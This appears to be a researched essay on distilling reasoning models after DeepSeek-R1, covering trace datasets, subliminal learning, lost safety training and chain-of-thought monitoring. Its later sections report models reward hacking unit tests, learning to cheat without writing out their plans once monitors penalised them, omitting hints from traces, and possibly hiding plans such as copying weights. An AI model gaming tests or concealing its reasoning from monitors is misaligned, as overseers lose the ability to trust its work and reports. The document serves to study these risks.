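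DeepSeek released only a sample of its 800,000 examples. This hardly limited others, who could generate more with the weights or the API. Running the full model took powerful hardware, and DeepSeek's instructions give an example with 16 H800 GPUs. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature paper, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" so that others could verify and improve the methods.

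The downloadable weights did not include the safety filter that DeepSeek recommends for services running R1, so whoever runs the downloaded model decides whether to use a filter. In DeepSeek's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% of the time with it.

### Clark's argument that control had become "moot"

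The best-known early argument about what this meant for policy came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. Clark, in *Import AI 397*, an issue of his newsletter, called the distillation result the most underhyped part of the release. His argument has four steps:

1. Fewer than a million examples from a strong reasoning model can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model.
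2. This works for any sufficiently powerful base model.
3. Anyone who wants to control AI capabilities must therefore control the websites and other platforms that serve the models, so that traces do not leak, as well as computing power and electricity.
4. R1 is now an open-weight source of traces, so these forms of control are "moot", and AI capabilities worldwide have taken "a one-way ratchet forward".

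The figure of 800,000 is right, but Clark's headline gives it in tokens instead of samples, which understates the amount of text by a factor of more than 5,000. Later in 2025, other researchers got results from far smaller sets of examples.

Clark gives Llama-70B as an example of an ordinary model, one not trained in "any kind of major RL paradigm". He presumably means reinforcement learning for reasoning, and in that sense he is right, but the version DeepSeek used, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was not a base model. Meta had already tuned it to follow instructions and match human preferences. The 1.5B and 7B Qwen student models had also already received extra training in mathematics.

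Even the general-purpose base models may have been trained on reasoning traces from the web. Because of this possibility, DeepSeek ran its 7B reinforcement learning experiment on a model from August 2024, before o1 was released. Of the six students, Llama-3.1-8B is probably the best evidence for Clark's claim, because it was a small general-purpose base model from July 2024 and solved half of the AIME problems after fine-tuning.

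The students' prior training doesn't matter much for Clark's conclusion, since tuned and raw models are both free to download and someone who wants a reasoning model can start from either as easily. It matters more when interpreting the experiment as evidence about learning, because the traces may have brought out abilities the students already had.

Six student models from two families can't establish a claim about every base model. All six improved to a useful level, across a nearly fifty-fold range of sizes, and DeepSeek's list of unsuccessful attempts mentions no failed student. V3-Base is a seventh case from a third family, but it is hardly independent, since the teacher was built on it. The phrase "sufficiently powerful" also makes the claim hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on a weak base model. It is safer to say that the method worked on popular open-weight models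 of early 2025, for mathematics, programming contests and, to a lesser degree, science questions. DeepSeek published no student scores for longer software projects, and on one benchmark of such work R1 itself improved only modestly on V3, from 42.0% to 49.2%.

Developers may have had little control left over the copying of reasoning when R1 came out. QwQ-32B-Preview already had open weights, and Huang and colleagues had trained a student model on o1's visible outputs in 2024. R1 raised the level of reasoning that anyone could copy from about 50% on AIME to about 80%.

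DeepSeek had also published its training method, so other developers could produce traces without R1. Clark mentions this and cites someone who had applied the technique to a Llama model. The failed 7B and 16B experiments suggest that the method works on fewer models than he implies, but a company with a large base model could use it for a few hundred thousand dollars, so hiding traces could delay such a company but not stop it.

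The release cannot be reversed in practice. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American. Dell's catalogue on Hugging Face now lists *DeepSeek-R1* as deprecated and warns that it may be removed, but removal would not affect existing copies. Governments can still restrict the large computing clusters needed to train new base models, but they cannot recover the weights of R1 or the base models that people have already downloaded.

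R1's release did not make hiding reasoning moot for models stronger than R1. All six students scored below R1 on every test in the table. R1's traces give a student no examples of how a better model solves the problems that R1 fails. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, which also hid its reasoning. A copier with R1's weights still had no access to o3's traces, so hiding them continued to protect the abilities that o3 had and R1 lacked. That protection shrinks each time someone releases a better open-weight model.

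A student model can surpass its teacher, because a developer can distill R1 into a model and then continue training it with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base but left that step to others for the six distilled models. Training on R1's traces replaces the early part of the developer's work, and training on hidden traces from a stronger model would replace more of it.

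## February to December 2025: smaller datasets and what the copies learned

DeepSeek trained its six students on about 800,000 examples. By early February 2025, two groups of researchers had each trained a student on about 1,000. These students scored between 50% and 57% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's student of the same size. A thousand solved problems seem far too few to teach a model mathematics, so researchers began to ask what the students were learning from the traces.

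### Choosing 1,000 examples out of 59,029

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Most were competition mathematics, but there were also science olympiad problems, law and logic tests, and questions from a doctoral exam in probability. They sent every question to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed Google model whose traces they could read at the time, and saved its trace and answer. Then they cut the collection down in three steps:

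1. They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581.
2. They removed every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could already solve. That left 24,496.
3. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort these by field, such as geometry or combinatorics. They picked a field at random and drew one question from it, favouring questions with long traces, and repeated this until they had 1,000 examples from 50 fields.

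The final set of 1,000 examples includes 384 that skipped the later filters because the researchers trusted their sources. The researchers did not require correct answers, and only 53.6% of the answers in the set were correct.

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven GPU hours, which would cost $14 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. The student's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% with budget forcing, in which a program adds the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to end its trace, to prolong its reasoning. The Gemini teacher scored 60.0%.

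The $14 cost does not include the 59,029 requests to Gemini, the test runs of both Qwen models or Claude's grading. A provider watching its API for copying would also have seen 59,029 questions rather than 1,000. The researchers could have run the Qwen filter before sending questions to Gemini, but they would still have needed more than 20,000 traces because the last step used trace lengths.

Selection made a large difference. A student trained on the selected 1,000 examples scored 50.0% on AIME, compared with 36.7% for 1,000 drawn at random. Training on 1,000 spread evenly across fields, with no regard for difficulty, gave 26.7%, the same as before training. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU hours and gave 53.3%. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the full set offers no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. But with only 30 AIME problems, their confidence interval runs from the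 full set being 13 points worse to 20 points better, so it could still be much better.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) used even fewer examples. The researchers started with tens of millions of mathematics problems, dropped those that a small model could solve, and kept only the 817 that R1 and other reasoning models often failed. They collected candidate solutions from R1, a model distilled from R1, several Qwen models and human experts, then read them and chose those that explained the hard steps in detail and included frequent checks of the work. Training on these solutions raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME from 16.5% to 57.1%.

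They also tested what made a training example good. Students trained on the best-written solutions to a set of 500 problems scored about 15 points higher on AIME than students trained on the worst-written solutions to the same problems. Replacing 500 easy problems with 500 from past AIME exams, all solved by R1, raised the score by 16 points.

Short solutions can do harm. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions, its AIME score fell to 6.5%.

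### Larger datasets and newer teachers

Other developers used R1 to produce large numbers of traces. On 6 February 2025 the startup Prime Intellect announced *SYNTHETIC-1* (2025), a planned public dataset of 1.4 million tasks with R1 as the teacher, and invited volunteers to contribute computing power. According to Clark in *Import AI 399*, it contained 777,000 mathematics problems, 313,000 open-ended science and engineering questions, 144,000 programming problems, 70,000 real software engineering problems and 61,000 tasks on understanding code. Clark thought it confirmed his argument about R1, and expected others to train even more powerful models on the data.

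For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes a good set of traces. In most, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and changed one thing at a time. They then applied the best choices to a set of 1.2 million examples (850,000 mathematics, 250,000 code and 100,000 science). The resulting student, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 69.0% on the 2024 AIME, up from 15.0% before training. In the same tests, DeepSeek's own 7B student scored 51.3%, and a model trained on 894,000 examples from SYNTHETIC-1 scored 40.7%.

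Some of their findings go against common practice. DeepSeek had discarded wrong answers, but Guha and colleagues found that no method of filtering answers clearly beat keeping them all. In an earlier version of their dataset, filtering had raised a 32B student's score by about two points and lowered a 7B student's by three. Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of 16. Asking the teacher each question 16 times was an easy way to get more data, and about as useful as finding new questions.

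Alibaba's QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although it scored 8 points below R1 on science questions and 9 points below it on one programming test. Students trained on its traces outscored those trained on R1's by about two points on average for code and nearly three for mathematics. Guha and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 1,000 s1 examples. The student trained on Claude's traces scored 87.0% on MATH500, compared with 93.0% with Gemini's and 95.4% with R1's.

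Newer models soon replaced R1 as a teacher. In July 2025 Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) announced four million traces from R1-0528, a later version of R1. More than 1,250 GPUs had helped produce them over three days. By 2026 researchers were using Qwen3 models as teachers, and in July 2026 the AI company CTGT published an experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which it ran from downloaded weights on its own servers. Developers who want open traces can now use teachers more than a year newer than R1.

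### Corrupted digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which parts of a trace a student model needs. They deliberately damaged 4,618 correct mathematics traces from an early version of QwQ in various ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

| Training traces | Average of four mathematics tests | AIME 2024 |
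|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.2% | 16.7% |
| Correct traces, unchanged | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced with random ones | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| All digits replaced with random ones | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% | 33.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% | 13.3% |
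| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% | 10.0% |

(The paper prints an average of 56.7% for the model before training, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and its content hardly does. Their shuffled traces are good evidence that structure matters. Every step in those traces is sound and about the right problem, but the student model gained almost nothing from training on them. Over 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider, so it had learned the wording of the traces but not when to change course.

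The second half is less convincing. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may still consist mostly of good steps. Random digits also do less damage than they seem to. If a program replaces 70% of digits with random ones, the correct digit still appears in a given place about 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus 7% by chance), and each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that learns these frequencies will still rank the correct digit first. When the program replaces every digit, all ten become equally likely, and the student's score falls to 2.7%. The student can therefore average out random errors, though not the consistent ones that shuffling introduces. This doesn't show that the content is unnecessary.

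When Guha and colleagues removed self-corrections such as "wait" from 12,000 traces, their student's average score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. This does not contradict the earlier result on such words, because their method also removed nearly all of the reasoning, cutting the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to about 330. Incomplete reasoning can be worse than none. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student that learned to operate websites succeeded 41.5% of the time with full traces, 33.6% with no traces, and 26.8% with traces cut off after 250 characters.

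### Does training on traces bring out ability or add it?

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student could already reason, because it had seen a great deal of reasoning in pre-training, and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. Ye and colleagues similarly hypothesize that if a model already has the knowledge, a few good demonstrations of how to use it are enough. The other explanation is that traces teach the student new methods, so a student with more to learn needs more traces.

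The best evidence for the first reading comes from training different base models on the same examples. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 817 examples and got 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The two models have the same size and architecture, but the newer one had much better mathematics and code in its pre-training data. Model size also matters. Training on a public set of 17,000 R1 traces raised the 32B Qwen2.5 model's score from 16.7% to 56.7% in Li and colleagues' tests, while a 7B model trained on the same set scored 14.3% in Guha and colleagues' tests, about the same as a model of that size without this training.

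Li and colleagues also gave models up to 128 attempts at each problem before training them on traces, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On a set of olympiad problems, a trained student solved about as many problems in one attempt as the same model had solved in 2 to 16 attempts before training. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts before training, gained little from it. One would expect this if training mainly makes a model's rare successes more common.

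Two further results support the same conclusion. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) measured which sentences in a trace a model attends to most while reading it. Before any training on its teacher's mathematics traces, a 3B Llama model's ranking of sentences already had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking of the teacher, one of DeepSeek's distilled models. Training raised this only to 0.78. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports the CTGT experiment, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained on financial reasoning and improved as much from its own corrected attempts as from text by DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT sells models trained in this way, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

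But the first reading has trouble with what happens to weaker models when they get more data.

| Student | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B | none | 16.5% to 26.7% |
| | 817 (Ye and colleagues) | 57.1% |
| | 1,000 (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 50.0% |
| | 17,000 (Li and colleagues) | 56.7% |
| | 800,000 (DeepSeek) | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | none | 15.0% |
| | 100,000 (Guha and colleagues) | 54.3% |
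| | 1.2 million (Guha and colleagues) | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | none | 4.7% |
| | 100,000 (Guha and colleagues) | 37.0% |
| | 800,000 (DeepSeek) | 50.4% |

These experiments used different teachers, questions and test settings, and started from either raw or instruction-tuned models, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. The 32B model got most of its improvement from the first thousand examples. Small amounts of the same kind of data did little for the small models, but 100,000 well-chosen examples raised the 8B Llama model's score from almost nothing to 37%. The same model had barely improved in Li and colleagues' experiment.

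It is hard to describe that as a reminder of something the Llama model already knew. The untrained model might have solved the same problems with enough attempts, as a defender of the first reading could argue, but given unlimited attempts a model will eventually write almost any short solution by luck. If a model needs thousands of attempts to solve a problem once before training, then for practical purposes training has added the ability.

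I expect both effects, in proportions that depend on the base model. A few good traces train a strong model to use what it has already learned, while hundreds of thousands can teach a weaker model methods it would hardly ever have found.

### Who can make a strong reasoner

If traces mostly bring out ability the base model already has, a developer mainly needs a good base model, which anyone can download, and a few hundred traces to make it reason. A provider would then gain little by hiding its traces, because a team could write that many solutions by hand. Some of the 817 solutions in LIMO may have come from people. Limiting how many questions customers can ask would not help much either. Governments that wanted to slow the spread of reasoning models would have to focus on pre-training instead.

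If traces add ability, a copier needs a lot of text from a good teacher model, and protecting the traces makes more sense. At about 11,600 tokens per trace, 1.2 million examples are roughly 14 billion tokens. Generating them would cost about $30,000 at DeepSeek's launch price for R1 and more than $800,000 at OpenAI's price for o1-preview, and a provider could notice a customer buying that much text. However, protecting traces only protects abilities that no open-weight teacher has.

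The first description fits better for a developer who starts from a strong open base model and wants competition-level mathematics, and the second for one who needs a small, cheap model or wants skills that the base model lacks. None of these experiments tested whether a thousand traces from a much stronger model could bring a student up to that model's level, and s1's student performed slightly worse than its teacher even with budget forcing.

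### Traces that a student cannot use

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) examines why good traces sometimes fail to help, and questions the assumption that a stronger teacher's correct trace is always better training material. It tests a correct trace by giving the student the first part and letting it finish the problem several times. If the student often succeeds, it can use the steps it has read. If it keeps failing, the trace may be too far from anything it can continue by itself. Each result applies to one student and one trace, so a trace that suits one model can be useless to another.

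This may help to explain why QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 for a 7B student. Another reason may be that a stronger model writes down less of its work. In the web-agent study, students did much worse (24.4% against 41.5%) when their teacher had a larger thinking budget. The larger budget did not make the teacher's visible traces longer, and the researchers suspect that it did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote something closer to a summary.

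Students that imitate traces can also learn accidental links between questions and answers, and then do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of problems. *MIND* (2026) cites several studies that found this. By contrast, Ye and colleagues report that their student, trained on 817 examples, improved on Chinese-language exams and science questions, although its training set contained no Chinese and little besides mathematics. Both findings can hold if the strong base model already had the necessary knowledge and the traces only changed how it worked through problems. Either way, a high AIME score is weak evidence of how well a copy will do on tasks unlike those in its training set.

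### Refusals and safety training

A student model that learns to reason from a teacher does not automatically learn to refuse the same requests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek gave R1 a late round of reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but documented no such training for the distilled students. DeepSeek generated the reasoning traces used to train the students before that round, so the traces could not have passed on its effects. Any refusals the students learned from the training set would have come from its general examples.

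The student can also lose its own safety training, as in Huang and colleagues' 2024 experiment with mathematics examples from o1. Hartman and colleagues, citing two other studies, write that distilled models often lose their teachers' safety training, so public traces offer a way to build powerful models without safeguards. One explanation is that a model's tendency to refuse is fairly shallow compared with its other abilities, so further training on almost anything can weaken it.

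Adding refusals to the training set may not be enough to keep a student model safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on a teacher's safe responses to jailbreaks in many languages, using only the answers and not the reasoning traces. The students became less safe and worse at school mathematics. The researchers think the students copied the wording of the refusals without learning the principle behind them.

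Training on the reasoning behind a refusal works better but does not fully solve the problem. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used seven reasoning models to explain their refusals, guided by safety policies, and trained six ordinary models on the results. The students still behaved unsafely at times whichever teacher they had, even after further reinforcement learning. Some weaker teachers produced safer students than stronger ones did, but those students lost more of their general ability.

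*ThinkSafe* (2026) has the student write its own safety examples instead. The researchers steer the model towards refusing harmful requests and have it write out its reasoning, then train it on these refusals together with its own normal answers to harmless requests. Removing the reasoning from the refusals left the models less safe. On a scale where lower is safer, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model averaged 29.5% with the reasoning and 44.4% without it. For the distilled 8B model, the figures were 19.1% and 33.7%.

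Training on safety examples from another model family could weaken a model's reasoning. A distilled DeepSeek model became 14.3 points safer with examples from Qwen3-1.7B, but Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning ability when it trained on the DeepSeek model's examples. A developer can thus restore some of the lost safety fairly easily, especially with the student's own text. The step is optional, so someone who wants a model without refusals can leave it out.

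### Subliminal learning

The losses above come from what is missing in the training set. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a different effect, which they called subliminal learning, where a student picks up a trait even though its training data has no references to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises the procedure. The researcher gives a teacher a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats, and collects its responses to unrelated questions. A student trained on those responses is then more likely to show the same preference. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) recounts one of the best-known cases, in which a teacher that liked owls wrote only sequences of numbers, and the student trained on them came to like owls as well.

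According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the same route that transmits a harmless affection for owls can also transmit misalignment, even after a developer has filtered out every visible sign of it. That would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on reading the traces before training on them.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same parameters. A simplified version fits in a few lines. Let both start at $\theta_0$, and suppose that giving the teacher its trait changed its parameters by a small amount $\delta$. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

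$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student's change never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input was about. Numbers will do as well as sentences about owls. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different $J$, the product is no longer a square, and nothing guarantees its sign.

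This argument covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) offers evidence that the alignment can last over many steps, using small networks that classify handwritten digits.

Researchers disagree about how strictly the effect depends on the models sharing a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* finds transfer between different models, but much weaker than within one model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites work in which traits passed between models when the questions covered a wide range of subjects.

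*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) challenges the shared-base condition most directly. It reports that teacher and student need not share initial parameters, pre-training data, size or even architecture. However, at least some of its experiments trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, which closed providers do not normally give out. The result therefore weakens the condition in principle, but it is less clear how much it changes for someone who copies traces through an API.

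The effect is also fragile. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 traits and found that transfer of any single trait varied a great deal, although related traits tended to transfer together. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect only with low-rank training, which saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters. The effect did not appear when the researchers trained the whole model, which is how the LIMO student was trained.

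This suggests that the risk from copying reasoning models is greatest inside a single company. DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students had different bases from their teacher, but R1 and its teacher both came from V3-Base, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes a check that developers who copy between such models could use without knowing which trait to look for.

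### A test of Chinese censorship

Many of the best-known open-weight teacher models are Chinese, and they avoid or soften answers on subjects that are sensitive in China. American companies that train on their text may worry that their own models will learn to do the same. Yu and colleagues tested this in the July 2026 experiment on gpt-oss-120b by training the model on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash and then asking it about politics.

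The test used 152 pairs of questions, each with one question that is sensitive in China and a similar one about another country. One pair asks about the famine during the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. V4 Flash's answer about the Chinese famine attributed it mainly to weather and mismanagement and gave no death toll, while its answer about the Soviet famine cited Stalin, forced collectivisation and three to five million deaths. Comparing the two answers separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss grim subjects. Four models from American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

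On the 76 pairs about core political topics, the average gap between the sensitive question and its match was:

| Model | Gap in censorship score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | +45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | +0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b trained on its own text | +0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b trained on V4 Flash's text | −1.4 |

The teacher's censorship is obvious, but none of it appears in the student. Yu and colleagues ran V4 Flash on their own servers, so the difference comes from the model itself and not from a hosting company's filter. They work for CTGT, which sells models to customers who would be reassured by this result, but they published the questions, scoring code and models so that others can repeat the test.

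The result is also roughly what one would expect, because the training text was about finance and gave the student no censored answers to imitate. The teacher and student came from different companies and had different base models, which makes subliminal transfer unlikely. The experiment did not test what happens when a developer trains a student on V4 Flash's answers about history or politics, where the student would train directly on the softened answers.

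## 2025 to 2026: monitoring reasoning that is hidden, public or copied

CTGT looked for inherited censorship in its student model's answers. A developer who wants to catch a model cheating or deceiving someone can also read its traces, which may contain a plan that the answer leaves out. OpenAI gave this kind of monitoring as a reason for hiding o1's traces in 2024. In 2025 and 2026, several laboratories measured how much a reader can learn from a trace, while Anthropic and Google stopped showing raw traces to most customers.

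### Catching a model that cheats on tests

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) describes an experiment with a reasoning model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. The model worked as an agent, able to take actions such as reading and editing files. For each task, it received a partly written program and instructions to make all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are small programs that check whether code does what it should.

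The model found ways to pass the tests without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In one trace it planned and wrote a function that would skip every test, then decided to add it to the project. Two hacks spread to nearly all the training tasks before OpenAI noticed them and fixed the bugs that allowed them.

To look for such cheating, OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to act as two monitors, one that read only the model's actions and one that also read its reasoning traces. The monitor with traces caught far more hacks. In OpenAI's chart, the share that only the action monitor caught is barely visible. The chart is good evidence that traces help, but it doesn't show that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because it leaves out hacks that both monitors missed.

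OpenAI expects the advantage to grow as models write more complicated code. A reviewer might never find a bug that a model planted in 10,000 lines, but would easily notice the phrase "Let's hack", which turned up often in the traces.

### Penalising suspicious traces

OpenAI then used the monitor in training and lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its trace. The model completed more tasks honestly and cheated less than one trained without the penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of those cases. In one of them, the trace lists several explanations for a bug, and the model then replaces the failing check with a line that does nothing.

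A simplified reward shows how this can happen. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point, a flagged trace costs λ points, and an honest attempt passes with probability *h*. The expected rewards are

$$\text{honest work: } h \qquad \text{cheating with a written plan: } 1-\lambda \qquad \text{cheating without one: } 1$$

If *h* is 0.3 and λ is 0.8, honest work earns 0.3 points, open cheating 0.2 and silent cheating 1. The penalty makes honest work better than open cheating, which would explain the improvement, but silent cheating still earns the most. The calculation assumes that the model can cheat without writing out a plan, and if it couldn't, the penalty would work as intended.

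The monitor in this experiment read only the traces, because OpenAI wanted to study their effect in isolation. A monitor that also read the edits could have caught the deleted check. The experiment is therefore a limited test of practical monitoring, but it still shows that the traces became much worse evidence once the model's reward depended on them.

OpenAI therefore recommends against strong training pressure on traces. The result supports its promise of 2024 not to train o1's traces for policy compliance.

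### Hints that the trace leaves out

A trace can be incomplete even if nobody has penalised it. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One hint quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* was "A Stanford professor says the answer is A". Another told the model it had unauthorized access to the system and that the answer was A. If a model answers B without the hint and A with it, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

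The Decoder reports that both reasoning models were more faithful than the ordinary models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The standard for comparison was low, since the article gives R1's rate of disclosing a hint as "at least" 1%. Computing's *AI models are hiding their reasoning on purpose* reports that the reasoning models often did not mention that they had used outside help or taken a shortcut.

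This kind of test cannot show that a model left out a hint "on purpose". A hint can shift the probabilities inside the network without the model mentioning it, and the trace would look the same if the model had omitted the hint deliberately.

Anthropic was already cautious about Claude 3.7's traces when it released the model in February 2025. It wrote in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) that models very often base decisions on factors they do not discuss, and that monitoring current models' traces therefore could not support strong arguments about their safety.

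### Tasks that require written reasoning

The programming and hint experiments probably produced different results because their tasks differ. A model can choose A on a professor's recommendation without working anything out, but getting round a test suite takes several steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) bases its argument on a similar distinction. It is a position paper with 41 authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations.

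They argue that a model has to write out its reasoning on some tasks because it cannot finish them otherwise, while on others it only tends to do so. The need comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers, and that information can return to the bottom only through a token the model has written. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform about 100 consecutive steps per token, and any longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. People can usually read that text because the model learned to write from human language.

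Korbak and colleagues think that much of the most serious misbehaviour, such as a model secretly copying its weights to another computer, would need long planning of this sort. They do not claim that a monitor would always catch it. The incriminating step might be short enough to stay inside the network, leaving only harmless work in the trace, and some dangerous actions may need very little reasoning.

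They also list several ways developers could lose this source of evidence. Reinforcement learning that rewards only results does nothing to keep a model's traces in readable language. Developers may train traces directly to be shorter or inoffensive. Training the answers to please people can also affect the traces, because the same parameters produce both. New designs might let a model reason at length without writing anything. Even a monitor used only to find and fix loopholes exerts some pressure, since over many training runs the hacks that survive will be those the monitor misses.

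Korbak and colleagues advise developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in the reports that accompany new models, and consider them when making training and release decisions. If monitorability falls during a training run, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether users should see traces. If users saw them, they could report problems, but a company might then train the traces to look safe to avoid embarrassment.

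### Scoring how much a monitor can tell

In December 2025 OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) followed up the call for measurement with 13 evaluations. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, and tests this in three ways:

- Researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell from the trace why the model's behaviour changed.
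- They choose a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and see whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- They check the result independently, for example for cheating in code, and see whether the monitor predicts it.

One of the scores is the product of two rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of true cases flagged} \times \text{share of other cases cleared}$$

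A monitor that flags 90% of cheating attempts and clears 80% of honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. The score therefore rewards a monitor for distinguishing cheating from honest attempts rather than for flagging as many attempts as possible.

Monitors that read traces did substantially better than monitors of actions and answers in almost every setting. Longer traces were easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did little damage to monitorability, which rose in their early steps. OpenAI called most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on one test of whether traces reveal sycophantic reasoning.

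Larger models were harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability, presumably because they can do more of their reasoning inside the network without writing it out. A developer can often get nearly the same ability and a more informative trace by running a smaller model for longer. This takes more computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once, so part of the pattern could be chance.

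If a trace contains too little information, the monitor can also ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it did "something sketchy". This helped mainly when the monitor could read the trace that the model wrote before answering, so a customer who can question a model but not read its traces gets only part of the benefit.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler measure developed at Google DeepMind. A language model grades traces for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models of 2025 scored high. But a trace could score well on both and still be unfaithful, for example if it gives a complete argument for answer A when the model chose A because of a hint. Emmons and colleagues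 present the measure as a complement to tests with models that try to evade monitoring.

### Can a model control its trace?

A model that could control what it writes in its trace could hide a plan from any reader. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tests for this control by giving models ordinary instructions about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. Across more than 13,000 tasks, the compliance rates of 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Telling them that someone was monitoring their traces raised compliance slightly.

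This is reassuring but indirect evidence, as OpenAI acknowledges. Avoiding capital letters for thousands of tokens may be harder than leaving out one incriminating sentence, and the tests gave the models no incentive to hide anything. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning traces. Control fell as traces got longer, and in one small open-weight model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

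By November the outlook was worse. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also from OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase a model's control over its traces, and that base models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing a trace. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. The two OpenAI studies do not necessarily conflict, because the effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the model and on what the training rewards. But the earlier result no longer supports a general expectation that more training will keep traces faithful to the model's reasoning.

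### What laboratories do with traces in late 2026

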